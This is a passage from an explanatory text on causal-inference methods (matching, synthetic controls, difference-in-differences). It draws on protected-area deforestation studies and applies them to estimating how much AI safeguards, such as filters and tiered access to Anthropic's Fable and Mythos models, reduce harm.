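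Joppa and Pfaff found that matching lowered the estimate in 119 countries and raised it in 24, where the simple comparison had understated the reserves' effect. After matching, the estimated effect was still positive in 75% of countries. According to the paper's abstract, matching cut the estimate by half or more in about 80% of countries, but the results show that this is the share where the estimate fell at all.

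These figures are limited because they describe land cover in a single year. A government may have created a reserve where the forest was still standing, so the later gap could partly reflect the forest's initial condition. Joppa and Pfaff tried to rule this out by looking only at reserves from before 1980, but governments could have chosen intact forest then too. When they used the change in land cover between 2000 and 2005, matching barely changed the average estimated benefit across countries (2.8 points before and 2.9 after), but it reduced the average weighted by protected area from 3.4 to 0.5. They consider the data on change noisy. The evidence that placement inflates the estimated benefit of reserves is strong, but the size of the correction depends on the measure.

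Where a safeguard is applied affects its true benefit as well as the bias in the estimate. Joppa and Pfaff found that protection had larger effects on flatter land and nearer to cities, and *Evaluating Interactions of Forest Conservation Policies on Avoided Deforestation* cites similar evidence from Costa Rica and Brazil. But even a small effect may be a large share of the threat. Colombia's reserves lost 1.54% of their forest over 15 years, while matched land lost 2.61%. The difference is only about one percentage point, but it means the reserves had about 40% less clearing. If AI safeguards behave similarly, an estimate from a dangerous product will overstate how many injuries the same filter would prevent on a less dangerous one.

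### Which way a developer's reasons push the estimate

As an invented example, suppose a safeguard reduces harm by 30% wherever a developer applies it, and similar systems without it cause 70 harms per million conversations. In one case, developers apply it to their riskiest systems, which would cause 140 harms per million conversations without it. In another, only careful firms adopt it, and their systems would cause 40 without it.

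| Who gets the safeguard | Harms without it (nobody can observe this) | Harms with it | Harms in the comparison systems | Apparent effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The riskiest systems | 140 | 98 | 70 | 40% increase |
| Systems from careful firms | 40 | 28 | 70 | 60% reduction |

The same safeguard looks dangerous in one row and twice as good as it is in the other. Let $h_T^1$ be the rate of harm in the treated systems, $h_T^0$ the rate they would have had without the safeguard, and $h_C^0$ the rate in the comparison systems. Then

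$$\frac{h_T^1}{h_C^0}=\frac{h_T^1}{h_T^0}\times\frac{h_T^0}{h_C^0}$$

A simple comparison gives the ratio on the left. It equals the true effect (0.7 here) multiplied by the ratio of the two groups' underlying risks, which is 2 for the riskiest systems and 4/7 for the careful firms. A safeguard that reduces harm by 30% will look useless if the treated systems started out 1/0.7, or about 1.43, times as risky as the comparison systems, and harmful if they started out riskier than that.

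An analyst can work out the direction of the bias by asking whether a reason for applying the safeguard tends to select units with higher or lower underlying harm.

| Reason for applying the safeguard | Underlying harm in the treated units | How a simple comparison makes the safeguard look |
|---|---|---|
| Dangerous capability | Higher | Worse than it is |
| Public outcry | Usually higher | Worse than it is |
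| Vulnerable users | Higher | Worse than it is |
| Law in one country | Higher or lower | Worse or better |
| Low cost | Usually lower | Better than it is |
| Generally careful culture | Lower | Better than it is |

These directions are deductions about AI, and the reserve studies cannot supply the size of the bias for a chatbot.

A developer may add a safeguard because a model has a dangerous capability. A model that can find security flaws in software needs a filter on cyberattacks more than a model that cannot, and it would do more damage without one, so comparing the two can understate the filter's effect. The bias can reverse if the analyst studies a different harm. The most capable model may also make the fewest medical mistakes, so an analyst counting bad medical advice could mistake the model's competence for an effect of the safeguards.

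When a company adds a filter in response to public outcry about its product, comparing that product with ones nobody complained about tends to make the filter look less effective than it is, because the other products were probably less harmful to begin with. Journalists may also watch the notorious product more closely afterwards and record a larger share of its harms. A before-after comparison tends to make the filter look more effective than it is if the company acted when harm was at a peak, as with xAI's chatbot Grok, because harm may have been about to fall anyway.

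Developers sometimes apply a safeguard because the users are vulnerable. OpenAI, for example, restricts accounts that seem to belong to teenagers. A self-harm filter on an app for lonely people would be another example, since its users are probably at higher risk than the users of a coding assistant, with or without the filter.

A parliament may require a safeguard by law because the harm is unusually common in its country, which makes the safeguard look less effective than it is. The country may also already protect consumers well in other ways, which makes the safeguard look more effective than it is. An advantage for the analyst is that a law applies to careful and careless companies alike, so a developer's private knowledge of which product is about to cause trouble has less influence on which products get the safeguard. This advantage shrinks if companies can avoid the law by staying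 out of the country, because the products that remain may be the ones for which compliance was easiest.

A developer may apply a safeguard where it costs the least, which is the closest parallel to placing reserves on steep land. A filter drives away the fewest customers where people rarely trigger it, which is also where it has the least harm to prevent. Computing costs can have the opposite effect if a developer pays for an expensive monitoring system only where it expects serious misuse.

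A company that adopts a safeguard because it is careful probably also tests its models for longer, fixes faults sooner and turns down risky customers. An analyst who compares it with careless companies will attribute the effects of all these practices to the safeguard. But the careful company may also detect more of the harm its models cause, in which case company records may understate its advantage.

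There are usually several reasons for applying a safeguard, and their effects on underlying risk multiply. If a model's capabilities double its risk and its developer's caution halves it, the two effects cancel out. Counting the reasons on each side therefore doesn't help without a rough idea of how large each effect is.

A biased comparison is still informative if every reason for applying the safeguard biases it in the same direction. Suppose an analyst is confident that a developer chose products to filter only because they were dangerous, and the filtered products still cause 10% less harm than the others. Chance aside, the true reduction must be larger than 10%. Similarly, if firms adopted a safeguard only because they were careful, a 60% reduction among them is an upper limit. These bounds depend on the list of reasons being right, and the bias may not run in the usual direction, since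 matching raised the estimate in 24 countries.

### One model with two levels of safeguards

The AI company Anthropic offers one underlying model under two names, so comparing the two versions avoids a confounder in most comparisons between AI systems, which is that the underlying models differ. According to *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (Anthropic, 9 November 2026), Fable has strong safeguards against misuse in cybersecurity and biology, and anyone can use it. Organisations doing beneficial work in those fields can apply for Mythos, which has fewer restrictions.

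Fable and Mythos use the same model, so a difference in harm between them cannot come from a difference in capability. They are like two plots in a conservation study that have the same soil, slope and rainfall.

However, the people on the two plots are very different. Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program*, a help page updated in October 2026, sets out in three tiers who can get reduced cybersecurity safeguards.

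- Defense Access is for work such as analysing malware and responding to attacks. Individuals can apply for it as well as organisations. Applicants verify their identity, describe their security work and, if they are organisations, confirm that they have certain security controls.
- Red Team Access is for organisations that break into systems with the owner's permission in order to find weaknesses. They must show evidence such as professional certifications or an accreditation, and confirm that they carry out background checks. Each may have up to 75 approved users.
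- Specialized Access is for organisations that test critical systems such as power grids. Anthropic reviews these applications together with the US government and allows up to 25 users.

Few assignment processes are written down in this much detail, and almost every criterion also affects harm. A person who has shown a passport and works for an accredited firm is less likely to attack a hospital than an anonymous member of the public. Applicants also select themselves. Anthropic suggests that people may need the programme if Claude blocks their security work, so the programme attracts users whose legitimate requests look most like attacks.

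The direction of the bias depends on what the analyst counts. Suppose the public would use the model in 10 real attacks per million conversations without the strong safeguards, and 7 with them. If vetted professionals using Mythos carry out 1 per million, the analyst would find seven times as much harm under the stronger safeguards. An analyst who counts working attack code instead would probably conclude that the safeguards prevent a great deal of it, even though much of the difference comes from Mythos users asking for such code because they write it for their jobs.

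The timing of the release complicates the counterfactual. According to Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026), Anthropic at first considered the model too disruptive for any existing safeguards to be sufficient, and only a handful of organisations had access. Less than three months later, in June 2026, it released Fable 5 to the public.

Even after adjusting for the growth in use, the analyst has to choose whether to compare the protected release with an unprotected release or with no release. Anthropic says the safeguards allowed it to offer Fable to everyone. Without them, the public might have had no access, and so could not have misused the model. The safeguards may therefore have increased total harm from this model compared with no release, even though they may have prevented a great deal of harm compared with an unprotected release. An analyst judging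 whether the filters work needs the comparison with an unprotected release. Someone judging the decision to release needs the comparison with no release, and must also count the benefits of public access.

Comparing a model with its later version does not isolate the effect of safeguards either, because other things change too. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1* (September 2026) reports that the new Fable is more capable and that Anthropic made changes in response to customers' complaints about price, data retention and safeguards. A lower price may attract different users, and a more capable model may help them do more damage.

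The application rules suggest a closer comparison. A firm that applies for Red Team Access and qualifies for a lower tier gets the lower tier while it waits. Anthropic aims to decide within two weeks but reports that high demand is causing delays. So at any moment, some firms that do similar work have different levels of safeguards partly because of their place in the queue. The match would still be imperfect, since applicants whose evidence is easy to check get faster decisions, and these are probably the better-established firms. Anthropic can also withdraw access from customers who break its rules, so an analyst should keep those customers in their original group to avoid dropping the worst cases from the Mythos figures. Even a good result would apply only to security professionals and would not show how much harm the general public would do with Mythos.

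## Selecting unprotected units that match the protected ones

Once analysts know why some units received an intervention, they can look for others that did not receive it even though similar reasons applied to them. Matching selects these comparison units by their pre-intervention characteristics. Stuart (2010), in *Matching Methods for Causal Inference*, advises analysts to finish the selection before looking at any outcomes. An analyst who knows which comparison makes a reserve look good may favour it, even without meaning to.

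### The steps in order

1. List the confounders that the assignment process points to.
2. Keep those that somebody measured before the intervention, along with those it cannot change, such as altitude.
3. Choose a rule for how alike two units are, and use it to match treated units with untreated ones.
4. Check whether the two groups are now alike, and try another rule if they are not.
5. Discard treated units that have no acceptable counterpart.
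6. State which units the answer now describes.

Schleicher and colleagues suggest choosing covariates (measured characteristics) by making a table that shows how each candidate relates to the choice of sites and to the outcome. They recommend including a covariate when its role is unclear. Stuart agrees, because leaving out an important confounder can cause a large bias, while including an irrelevant covariate usually reduces precision only a little. If the sample is too small to include every covariate, Stuart would give priority to those that predict the outcome. Studies that match only on easily obtained covariates, such as age and sex, generally perform poorly. Matching also helps with unmeasured confounders to the extent that they are correlated with measured ones. For instance, plots at the same distance from a road may have similar land prices.

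Researchers studying old reserves often have to relax the rule about timing and match on characteristics measured after protection began. Jago, Gizaw and colleagues (2026), in *Trade-offs between nature and people in Ethiopia’s protected areas*, matched land on its forest, grassland, farmland and population in 2000, although the reserves they studied already existed by then. If a reserve had saved half its forest before 2000, the estimate would exclude that benefit, because the matched land had just as much forest in 2000. The estimate covers only the effect of protection after 2000, which is the period Jago and colleagues wanted to assess. They also repeated the analysis leaving out different combinations of these covariates. Matching on earlier values of the outcome needs particular care because it can bias a comparison of changes.

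### Four ways to decide what counts as similar

Exact matching pairs units that have identical values on every covariate. This leaves no doubt about how close a match is, but fewer units have a match as covariates are added. Stuart cites a 1947 study by Chapin that began with 671 treated and 523 untreated subjects and found only 23 pairs that agreed on six characteristics. The method works best for a few important categories, such as country or type of habitat.

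Coarsened exact matching, which Iacus, King and Porro set out in *Causal Inference without Balance Checking* (2012), relaxes this requirement. The analyst divides each covariate into bands, groups units with the same combination of bands into cells, and discards any cell that lacks either treated or untreated units. This usefully lets the analyst decide in advance how much difference is tolerable. If farmers are as likely to clear land 12 km from a road as land 14 km away, both distances can go in one band. But two nearly identical plots may fall in different bands, and the number of cells multiplies with each new covariate.

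Mahalanobis distance measures how far apart two units are on all covariates together. If $X_i$ and $X_j$ are the lists of covariates for units $i$ and $j$, the distance is

$$D_{ij}=(X_i-X_j)'\,\Sigma^{-1}(X_i-X_j)$$

where $\Sigma$ is a matrix of the covariates' variances and covariances. An analyst estimating the effect on the treated calculates it from the untreated group. With a single covariate, the formula gives the squared difference in standard deviations. With several, it puts kilometres and degrees on a common scale and allows for covariates that tend to rise and fall together. According to Stuart, it can work quite well with fewer than eight covariates but performs worse with many, or with covariates that are far from normally distributed.

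The propensity score is a unit's probability of receiving the intervention, given its covariates:

$$e(X)=P(Z=1\mid X)$$

Analysts usually estimate the propensity score with logistic regression and match units whose scores, or the log-odds of those scores, are close. This can reduce, for example, fifty covariates to one number. Among units with the same true score, the treated and untreated groups have the same mix of covariates, but any two individual units can still be very different.

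In an invented example, a protected plot has a 20-degree slope and lies 20 km from the nearest road, and three unprotected plots could serve as its match. Among unprotected plots in the region, the standard deviation is 10 km for distance and 5 degrees for slope. The correlation between the two is 0.8, because remote land tends to be steep. The log-odds of protection are −5 + 0.1 × distance + 0.1 × slope. For coarsened exact matching, the analyst puts plots 10–25 km from a road with slopes of 15–25 degrees in one cell.

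| Plot | Distance to road | Slope | Same cell as the protected plot? | Mahalanobis distance | Propensity score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Protected | 20 km | 20° | | | 0.27 |
| A | 26 km | 23° | No | **0.4** | 0.48 |
| B | 23 km | 18° | **Yes** | 1.2 | 0.29 |
| C | 30 km | 10° | No | 22.8 | **0.27** |

Exact matching finds nothing, and each of the other methods selects a different plot. For plot A, the Mahalanobis calculation is

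$$\begin{pmatrix}6&3\end{pmatrix}\begin{pmatrix}100&40\\40&25\end{pmatrix}^{-1}\begin{pmatrix}6\\3\end{pmatrix}=0.4$$

Plot A is more remote and steeper than the protected plot. More remote land in this region is usually steeper, so the formula gives a small difference. Plot B is more similar to the protected plot on each covariate, but it is more remote and less steep, an unusual combination that increases the calculated difference. Plot C has the same propensity score as the protected plot because its extra 10 km from the road raises the chance of protection exactly as much as its gentler slope lowers it.

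Plot C could be a bad match. If farmers care about slope and not about roads, they will clear more of plot C than they would have cleared of the protected plot, and the reserve will look more effective than it is. Across many pairs, such errors should roughly cancel out. King and Nielsen (2015), in *Why Propensity Scores Should Not Be Used for Matching*, argue that this is not enough. They show that discarding units by propensity score often makes the groups less alike and the estimate more biased, because the method imitates an experiment that randomizes without regard to the covariates. This is a reason to check the covariates themselves after matching, however close the scores are.

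Most of these methods can use a caliper, which is the largest difference the analyst will accept between matched units. It rules out the nearest unit as a match if that unit is still too different. *Optimal caliper widths for propensity-score matching* describes calculations by Cochran and Rubin for a single confounder, in which a caliper of 0.2 standard deviations removed 99% of the bias and a caliper of 1.0 removed 74%. However, a narrower caliper leaves more treated units unmatched.

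The analyst must also decide whether to use an unprotected unit in more than one match, which statisticians call matching with replacement. Reusing the best comparison units often reduces bias, especially when there are few of them, but the estimate may then depend on a handful of units. If one unprotected chatbot is matched to ten protected ones and a newspaper investigates it, the resulting jump in recorded harm is counted ten times.

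### Checking the balance

The usual measure of balance is the standardized mean difference, which an analyst calculates for each covariate:

$$\text{SMD}=\frac{\bar X_T-\bar X_C}{s_T}$$

Here $\bar X_T$ and $\bar X_C$ are the averages in the treated and comparison groups, and $s_T$ is the standard deviation in the full treated group. If protected plots lie 20 km from a road on average, with a standard deviation of 8 km, and matched plots lie 18.4 km away, the standardized difference is 1.6/8 = 0.2. Many researchers accept absolute values below 0.25. Schleicher and colleagues note that a threshold of 0.1 is more effective at reducing bias. The difference in this example is above that threshold.

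Neither threshold guarantees a small bias, because the bias also depends on how strongly the covariate affects the outcome. Suppose forest loss falls by 4 percentage points with each standard deviation of distance from a road. An imbalance of 0.25 standard deviations would then create a false effect of 1 percentage point, about as large as the estimated effect of Colombia's reserves. It makes sense to apply the stricter threshold at least to the covariates that affect the outcome most, and to adjust for the remaining differences with regression, as both Stuart and Schleicher et al. recommend.

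Groups can also differ even when their averages match. If all the plots in one group lie 20 km from a road, while half the plots in another lie beside the road and half lie 40 km away, the average distance in both groups is 20 km. Stuart therefore suggests also comparing squares and combinations of covariates, and cites a rule that the variance of the propensity score in one group should be between half and twice that in the other.

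A significance test is a poor check on balance. Discarding comparison units at random doesn't make the groups more alike, but it reduces the test's power, so the test is more likely to show no significant difference. *A review of the use of propensity score diagnostics* covered 894 medical articles in prominent journals. About a fifth reported no balance check, and significance tests were the most common check among the rest.

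Jago and colleagues tried several methods on each of their three samples and kept the one that gave the best combination of balance and coverage.

| Sample | Method chosen | Treated units kept | Largest imbalance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Land in strict reserves | Propensity score, caliper of 0.5 standard deviations, with replacement | 93% | 0.16 |
| Land in less strict reserves | Mahalanobis distance, without replacement | 98% | 0.13 |
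| Households near reserves | Propensity score, caliper of 1 standard deviation, without replacement | 75% | 0.11 |

All three matches meet the 0.25 threshold but not the 0.1 threshold. The match with the widest caliper has the best balance, so an analyst can't judge a match by its caliper alone.

Jago and colleagues found that strict reserves reduced the spread of farmland by 44%, and that households near reserves lost 1.2 more months of adequate food than matched households. Because so many matching choices are defensible, they also ran 248 alternative versions of the land analysis and 56 of the household analysis. In the valid alternatives, at least 87% of the estimates for each significant land result pointed the same way as the main analysis, as did all the estimates for food. For household possessions, where the main analysis had also found a loss, only 70% did. The finding on food is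 therefore much more robust to changes in the matching than the finding on possessions. However, agreement among the versions does not rule out bias from a confounder that they all omit.

### Treated units that nothing resembles

Some treated units have no untreated counterpart. Schleicher and colleagues give the example of a region where intact habitat survives only on mountain tops and every mountain top is protected. No method can then separate the effect of protection from the effect of being on a mountain. Matching can estimate the effect of protection only within the range of covariates where both treated and untreated units exist, which statisticians call the region of common support.

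A large share of the protected units may have no suitable match. McNicol, Keane and colleagues (2023), in *Protected areas reduce deforestation and degradation and enhance woody growth*, used satellite radar to estimate changes in the carbon stored in southern African woodlands. They applied coarsened exact matching to each reserve and found no suitable comparison for 45% of the protected wooded area, mostly the most remote parts. In the rest, carbon stocks grew by 0.53% a year, compared with 0.08% on matched unprotected land.

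The difference of 0.45 percentage points applies to the more accessible 55% of the protected woodland. The remote part may well gain less from protection, since fewer people threaten it. If protection made no difference there, the average for the whole network would be about 0.25 points, assuming the same amount of carbon per hectare throughout. McNicol and colleagues left the remote areas out because they preferred a less biased estimate for fewer places. That choice is reasonable as long as nobody quotes 0.45 as the effect for the whole network.

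Discarding surplus untreated units does much less harm than discarding treated ones. The effect on the treated still describes the same treated units, and Stuart explains that precision depends mainly on the size of the smaller group. An analyst with 500 protected plots and 50,000 unprotected ones can usually ignore most of the unprotected plots.

### What matching has shown about reserves

Geldmann, Manica and colleagues (2019), in *A global-level assessment of the effectiveness of protected areas*, applied the method to 12,315 protected areas in 152 countries. They divided the world into squares of about 77 square kilometres and measured how human pressure changed between 1995 and 2010, using an index that combines population density, lights visible at night and the share of land under crops.

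They required an exact match on country, land cover, soil type and soil nutrients, and used propensity scores to match on elevation, slope, accessibility, temperature, rainfall and the initial human footprint. They also considered coarsened exact matching, which performed far worse on their data, and Mahalanobis distance, which would have meant excluding 21% of the data.

On average, the protected areas had not slowed the growth of human pressure compared with matched land. Pressure grew more slowly inside them than on matched land in North America, Australasia and the region covering Europe, North Africa and northern Asia, but faster in sub-Saharan Africa, Latin America, and South and Southeast Asia. Cropland accounted for much of the poor result. When Geldmann and colleagues looked only at forests in the Brazilian Amazon, Madagascar and Sumatra, they found that protection helped, as earlier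 studies had.

The average does not prove that reserves achieve nothing. All the reserves existed by 1995, so the study compares changes during protection and misses anything they had achieved before then. Geldmann and colleagues also point out that farmers in the tropics had already taken most of the accessible, suitable land outside reserves by 1995, which may have pushed later expansion inside. They also suggest that hidden bias, meaning bias from an unmeasured confounder, may explain the result. Officials may have used local knowledge to protect places where pressure was about to rise, and none of the ten covariates would capture that.

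Most of the evidence on reserves has the same weakness. Papunen, Maeda and Eklund (2026), in *Earth observation and causal inference in assessing protected area effectiveness*, reviewed 275 studies from 189 articles that measured the effects of reserves from satellites or aircraft. About 80% relied on matching alone, or 86.5% including those that combined it with another method, and roughly half of all the studies used propensity scores. Only 4% used BACI and 1% used difference-in-differences, which are counted separately in the review.

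The main reason is a lack of old data, because many reserves are decades old and some of the most widely used satellite records begin around 2000. Matching can work with later outcomes alone, but unlike a before-after-control-impact (BACI) design, it cannot remove the effect of a permanent, unmeasured difference between sites.

Papunen and colleagues found that researchers rarely stated the assumptions behind their causal claims, and that only a minority tested how sensitive their results were. Results have held up where researchers tested them against unmeasured confounders, but researchers who suspect their result is fragile may be less likely to run the test. Most of the 275 studies found that reserves help on balance, and that conclusion is best supported for tropical forests, where most of the data come from.

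### Matching AI systems

Nobody has established which covariates matter most for AI systems, but the reasons developers have for applying safeguards suggest seven to begin with.

| Covariate | Why it may be a confounder | What outsiders can usually see |
|---|---|---|
| Capability | More capable models can do more damage and tend to get stronger safeguards. | Scores on public benchmarks |
| User mix | Developers restrict products that attract teenagers or other vulnerable people. | Very little, since ages and occupations sit in account records |
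| Task | People ask a companion app and a coding assistant for different things. | What the product is for, but not what people do with it |
| Language | A filter may launch first in English, and models make different mistakes in different languages. | Which languages the product supports, but rarely how much people use each |
| Country | Laws differ, and so do the risks people face. | Where the product is available, but rarely how much people use it there |
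| Price | Free products attract different users, and cheap ones leave less money for monitoring. | List prices, but not private discounts |
| Surface | Safeguards in an app may not apply to companies that build on the model directly. | Which surfaces exist, but not how much traffic each has |

An outsider can match on price, surface and benchmark scores, but who the users are and what they use the system for probably affect harm at least as much. Matching on the public covariates alone would be similar to what studies do when they match on whatever data is easiest to obtain. The developer has the rest of the data, so a convincing match usually needs its cooperation.

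Even with complete data, there are too few products to match closely on all seven covariates. If 15 products have a safeguard and 15 do not, there are 15 × 15 = 225 possible pairs. Dividing each covariate into three bands creates 3⁷ = 2,187 cells, so if products fell into cells at random, the expected number of matched pairs would be 225/2,187, or about 0.1. With two bands per covariate, it would be about 1.8, but the matches would be crude. Real products cluster more than this, but similar products often have similar safeguards, so few of the matched pairs would differ in treatment.

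Propensity scores don't solve the problem, because with 30 products and seven covariates, a logistic regression may predict almost perfectly which products have the safeguard. Products with the safeguard would then have scores near one and those without it would have scores near zero, with hardly any overlap.

The shortage is worst among frontier developers, the handful of companies that build the most capable models. If all of them filter requests about biological weapons, the only unfiltered models are weaker ones, and a comparison would mix the effect of the filter with the effect of capability. If one company doesn't filter, it becomes the match for all the others, and anything else unusual about that company looks like an effect of the filter.

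A developer can get many more units by matching its own accounts or conversations, but its rules may prevent overlap between the protected and unprotected groups. If OpenAI's age restrictions follow strictly from its model's age estimate, no unrestricted account has the same estimate as a restricted one. Schleicher and colleagues describe an alternative for such sharp rules, regression discontinuity, which compares units just above and just below the cutoff. It supports strong causal conclusions, but only about accounts near the cutoff, where the model's age estimates are least certain, so it could not show how the restrictions affect a user who is obviously 13.

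Analysts could also match users across countries. OpenAI scheduled age prediction for the European Union some weeks after its initial rollout. Switzerland is outside the EU but shares languages with Germany, France, Italy and Austria. If the system reached Switzerland earlier, an analyst could match Swiss users with users in those countries on language, income and age. A gap of a few weeks might be long enough to compare chatbot answers, but not injuries.

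### Building a comparison for a single unit

When only one unit receives an intervention and no other resembles it closely, analysts usually build a synthetic control, which is a weighted average of several untreated units that reproduces the treated unit's history before the intervention. Conservation scientists have used the method for individual forest carbon projects, but only 1.5% of the studies in the review by Papunen and colleagues used it for reserves.

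Let unit 1 be the treated unit and units 2 to $J+1$ the untreated ones. The analyst chooses weights $w_j$ that make the weighted average of the untreated units as close as possible to the treated unit over the months before the intervention:

$$\min_{w}\ \sum_{t\,\le\,T_0}\Big(Y_{1t}-\sum_{j=2}^{J+1}w_jY_{jt}\Big)^2\quad\text{with } w_j\ge 0\ \text{ and }\ \sum_{j=2}^{J+1}w_j=1$$

Here $Y_{jt}$ is the outcome for unit $j$ in month $t$, and $T_0$ is the last month before the intervention. Many versions also match on other covariates. The estimated effect in a later month is the treated unit's outcome minus the average of the comparison units' outcomes in that month, using the same weights.

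The following invented figures are harms per million conversations. The chatbot gets a filter after month 3.

| | Month 1 | Month 2 | Month 3 | Month 4 (after the filter) | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot with the filter | 50 | 46 | 44 | 33 | |
| Chatbot A | 60 | 52 | 48 | 44 | 0.5 |
| Chatbot B | 40 | 40 | 40 | 40 | 0.5 |
| Chatbot C | 90 | 95 | 100 | 110 | 0 |
| Synthetic control | 50 | 46 | 44 | 42 | |

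An equally weighted average of A and B matches the treated chatbot's history exactly, although neither resembles it alone. C gets no weight because including it would make the fit worse. In month 4, this average, called the synthetic control, has 42 harms and the treated chatbot has 33, so the estimated effect is −9. A before-after comparison would give −11 because it would include the decline in harm that was already under way.

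Schleicher and colleagues point out that the method is only as credible as its fit before the intervention. Since the weights cannot be negative and must add up to one, the mixture stays within the range of the untreated units. If the treated chatbot had 120 harms per million in every month and no other chatbot had more than 100, no mixture could reproduce that rate. This problem arises when a developer applies a safeguard to its most dangerous product.

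A close fit can also occur by chance. Three months of data are enough to illustrate the calculation but far too few to trust the fit, because some combination of a dozen chatbots will probably reproduce three random numbers. A fit over a longer history is better evidence, but an AI product's history usually spans several models, which makes it hard to separate differences between the models from the trend. The analyst also needs the same measure of harm for every chatbot, and developers seldom publish comparable figures.

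Analysts commonly judge whether a gap could be due to chance by repeating the calculation for each untreated unit as if it had received the intervention, then checking whether the real gap is unusually large. With five untreated chatbots, if all six chatbots were equally likely to show the largest gap, the treated one would show it one time in six by chance. Reducing that chance to 5% requires at least 19 untreated chatbots, all with good records, and there are not that many frontier AI developers.

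## Comparing change over time in the two groups

Comparing how harm changed in each group removes lasting differences between the groups, including unmeasured ones that matching misses. If one chatbot has always attracted lonelier users than its match, any constant difference in harm that results cancels out when the analyst subtracts each group's earlier figure from its later one.

### The formula and its regression form

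Let $\bar Y$ be an average outcome, T the treated group and C the comparison group, with 1 for before and 2 for after. The difference-in-differences estimate is

$$\hat\tau=(\bar Y_{T2}-\bar Y_{T1})-(\bar Y_{C2}-\bar Y_{C1})$$

For the two wetlands described at the start, this gave +10 birds. Analysts usually obtain the same number from a regression, which also provides a standard error and can handle many units and periods:

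$$Y_{it}=\alpha_i+\phi_t+\beta D_{it}+\varepsilon_{it}$$

Here $\alpha_i$ is the unit effect, which covers everything about unit $i$ that stays the same over time. The time effect $\phi_t$ covers whatever changes all units equally in period $t$. $D_{it}$ is 1 when unit $i$ has the intervention in period $t$ and 0 otherwise, $\beta$ is the estimated effect, and $\varepsilon_{it}$ is the unexplained remainder. In the wetlands example, the unit effect is 100 for the protected wetland and 60 for the unprotected one, the time effect after protection is −20, and $\beta$ is 10. The protected wetland therefore has 100 − 20 + 10 = 90 birds after protection.

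Roth, Sant'Anna and colleagues (2022), in *What's Trending in Difference-in-Differences?*, set out what has to be true for this number to equal the effect on the treated. The main requirement is parallel trends. If $Y_t(0)$ is the untreated outcome in period $t$ and $Z$ is 1 for the treated group, then

$$E[Y_2(0)-Y_1(0)\mid Z=1]=E[Y_2(0)-Y_1(0)\mid Z=0]$$

This comparison allows for selection bias as long as the bias is the same size in both periods. For example, a developer can put filters on its most dangerous products without spoiling the estimate. But the estimate will be wrong if the developer picks products that were about to become more dangerous.

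The intervention must also have no effect before it starts. If landowners hear that a reserve is coming and rush to clear their trees, forest loss before protection will be unusually high, and the later fall will make the reserve look more effective than it is. Baker, Callaway and colleagues (2025), in *Difference-in-Differences Designs*, advise counting treatment from the announcement in such cases. The same advice would apply to an age check that a company announces a month ahead, since some teenagers may change their stated age before it starts.

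### Why similar earlier trends are not proof

Analysts usually check how both groups changed over several periods before the intervention. If the groups rose and fell together for years, it is more plausible that they would have kept doing so. But the parallel trends assumption is about how the treated group would have changed afterwards without the intervention, which nobody observes. According to *Valid Inference when Testing Violations of Parallel Trends for Difference-in-Differences* (2025), the assumption is untestable when all treated units start treatment at the same time. When they start at different times, analysts can partly test some versions of it.

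A hidden difference between the groups can also bias the comparison if its effect on harm changes. Park, Lipkovich and colleagues (2026), in *Proximal Difference-in-Differences for Causal Learning under Confounding and Outcome Drift*, point out that parallel trends requires the influence of hidden factors to stay constant over time. Suppose 3% of one chatbot's users are in crisis and 1% of another's, and neither share changes. The harm rates may run parallel for years. If both developers then get equally better at answering people in crisis, harm will fall three times as much on the first chatbot, and the comparison will wrongly attribute the extra fall to any filter added to that chatbot in the same month. Park and colleagues note that technology companies' historical logs are unstable because platforms and users' behaviour keep changing.

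Statistical tests of earlier trends often miss real differences, especially when the data are noisy. *Investigating Impacts of Health Policies Using Staggered Difference-in-Differences* (2023) examined antibiotic prescribing after the adoption of an online consultation system. In the year before the late adopters started using it, their prescribing differed from the expected trend by 0.4 items per 1,000 patients per month, with a 95% interval from −0.3 to 1.1. Because this interval includes zero, the usual test would not detect a difference. But when the analysts assumed that the earlier difference in trend continued in a straight line, none of the estimated effects after adoption remained statistically significant.

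Roth and colleagues add that publishing or pursuing only the analyses that pass such a test can distort the results. They recommend asking how badly parallel trends would have to fail before the conclusion changed. One approach is to assume that the failure after the intervention was no larger than the largest one before it. For example, if the changes at the two wetlands had never differed by more than 4 birds in earlier periods of the same length, the reserve's effect would lie between 6 and 14 birds, ignoring sampling error. If the largest difference had been 12, the effect would lie between −2 and 22.

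*Using Multiple Pre-treatment Periods to Improve Difference-in-Differences and Staggered Adoption Designs* (Egami and Yamauchi, 2021) explains that data from more periods before protection can also make an estimate more precise and allow a weaker assumption. If the protected wetland had regularly lost 3 more birds per period than the other one, the analyst might assume that this would have continued without protection. The expected change would then be −23 instead of −20, and the estimated effect would be +13.

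### Absolute or proportional change

In an invented example, one product gets a safeguard and a comparison product does not. Harm falls in both.

| Harms per million sessions | Before | After | Absolute change | Proportional change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safeguarded product | 40 | 22 | −18 | −45% |
| Comparison product | 20 | 14 | −6 | −30% |

If the safeguarded product's rate would have fallen by the same amount as the comparison group's without the safeguard, it would have gone from 40 to 34 harms per million, so the safeguard prevented 12 per million, a 35% reduction. If it would have fallen by the same percentage instead, it would have gone from 40 to 28, so the safeguard prevented 6 per million, a 21% reduction.

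The choice between the absolute and proportional assumptions can reverse the conclusion. If the safeguarded product had ended at 30 instead of 22, the safeguard would appear to have reduced harm by 12% under the absolute assumption and increased it by 7% under the proportional one.

The two assumptions can both be true only if the groups start at the same level or the untreated outcome doesn't change. *When Is Parallel Trends Sensitive to Functional Form?* (2020) proves more generally that parallel trends holds on every scale only if a similar condition holds for the whole distribution of untreated outcomes, not just its average. Roth and colleagues think this is unlikely in most settings without random assignment.

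Likewise, the reserve in the wetland example saved 10 birds only if both wetlands would have lost the same number of birds without it. The unprotected wetland lost a third of its birds. If the protected wetland would also have lost a third without the reserve, it would have had about 67 left, and the reserve saved about 23.

An analyst should therefore have a reason for choosing one scale over the other. A drop in the number of vulnerable users would probably reduce harm by a similar percentage on two chatbots, which favours the proportional assumption. If a shared supplier fixes a fault and this removes the same number of harms per million from each chatbot, the absolute assumption is better. Earlier data may help the analyst decide, but if harm hardly changed before the safeguard, the trends will look parallel on both scales. In that case, reporting both estimates, 21% and 35%, is more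 honest than choosing one.

### Regression to the mean

Matching units on their earlier outcomes makes the choice of scale matter less, because the two groups start at the same level, but it can also make a safeguard appear to have an effect when it has none. Any single measurement is partly luck, so an unusually high or low one tends to be followed by one closer to the unit's own long-run average. Statisticians call this regression to the mean.

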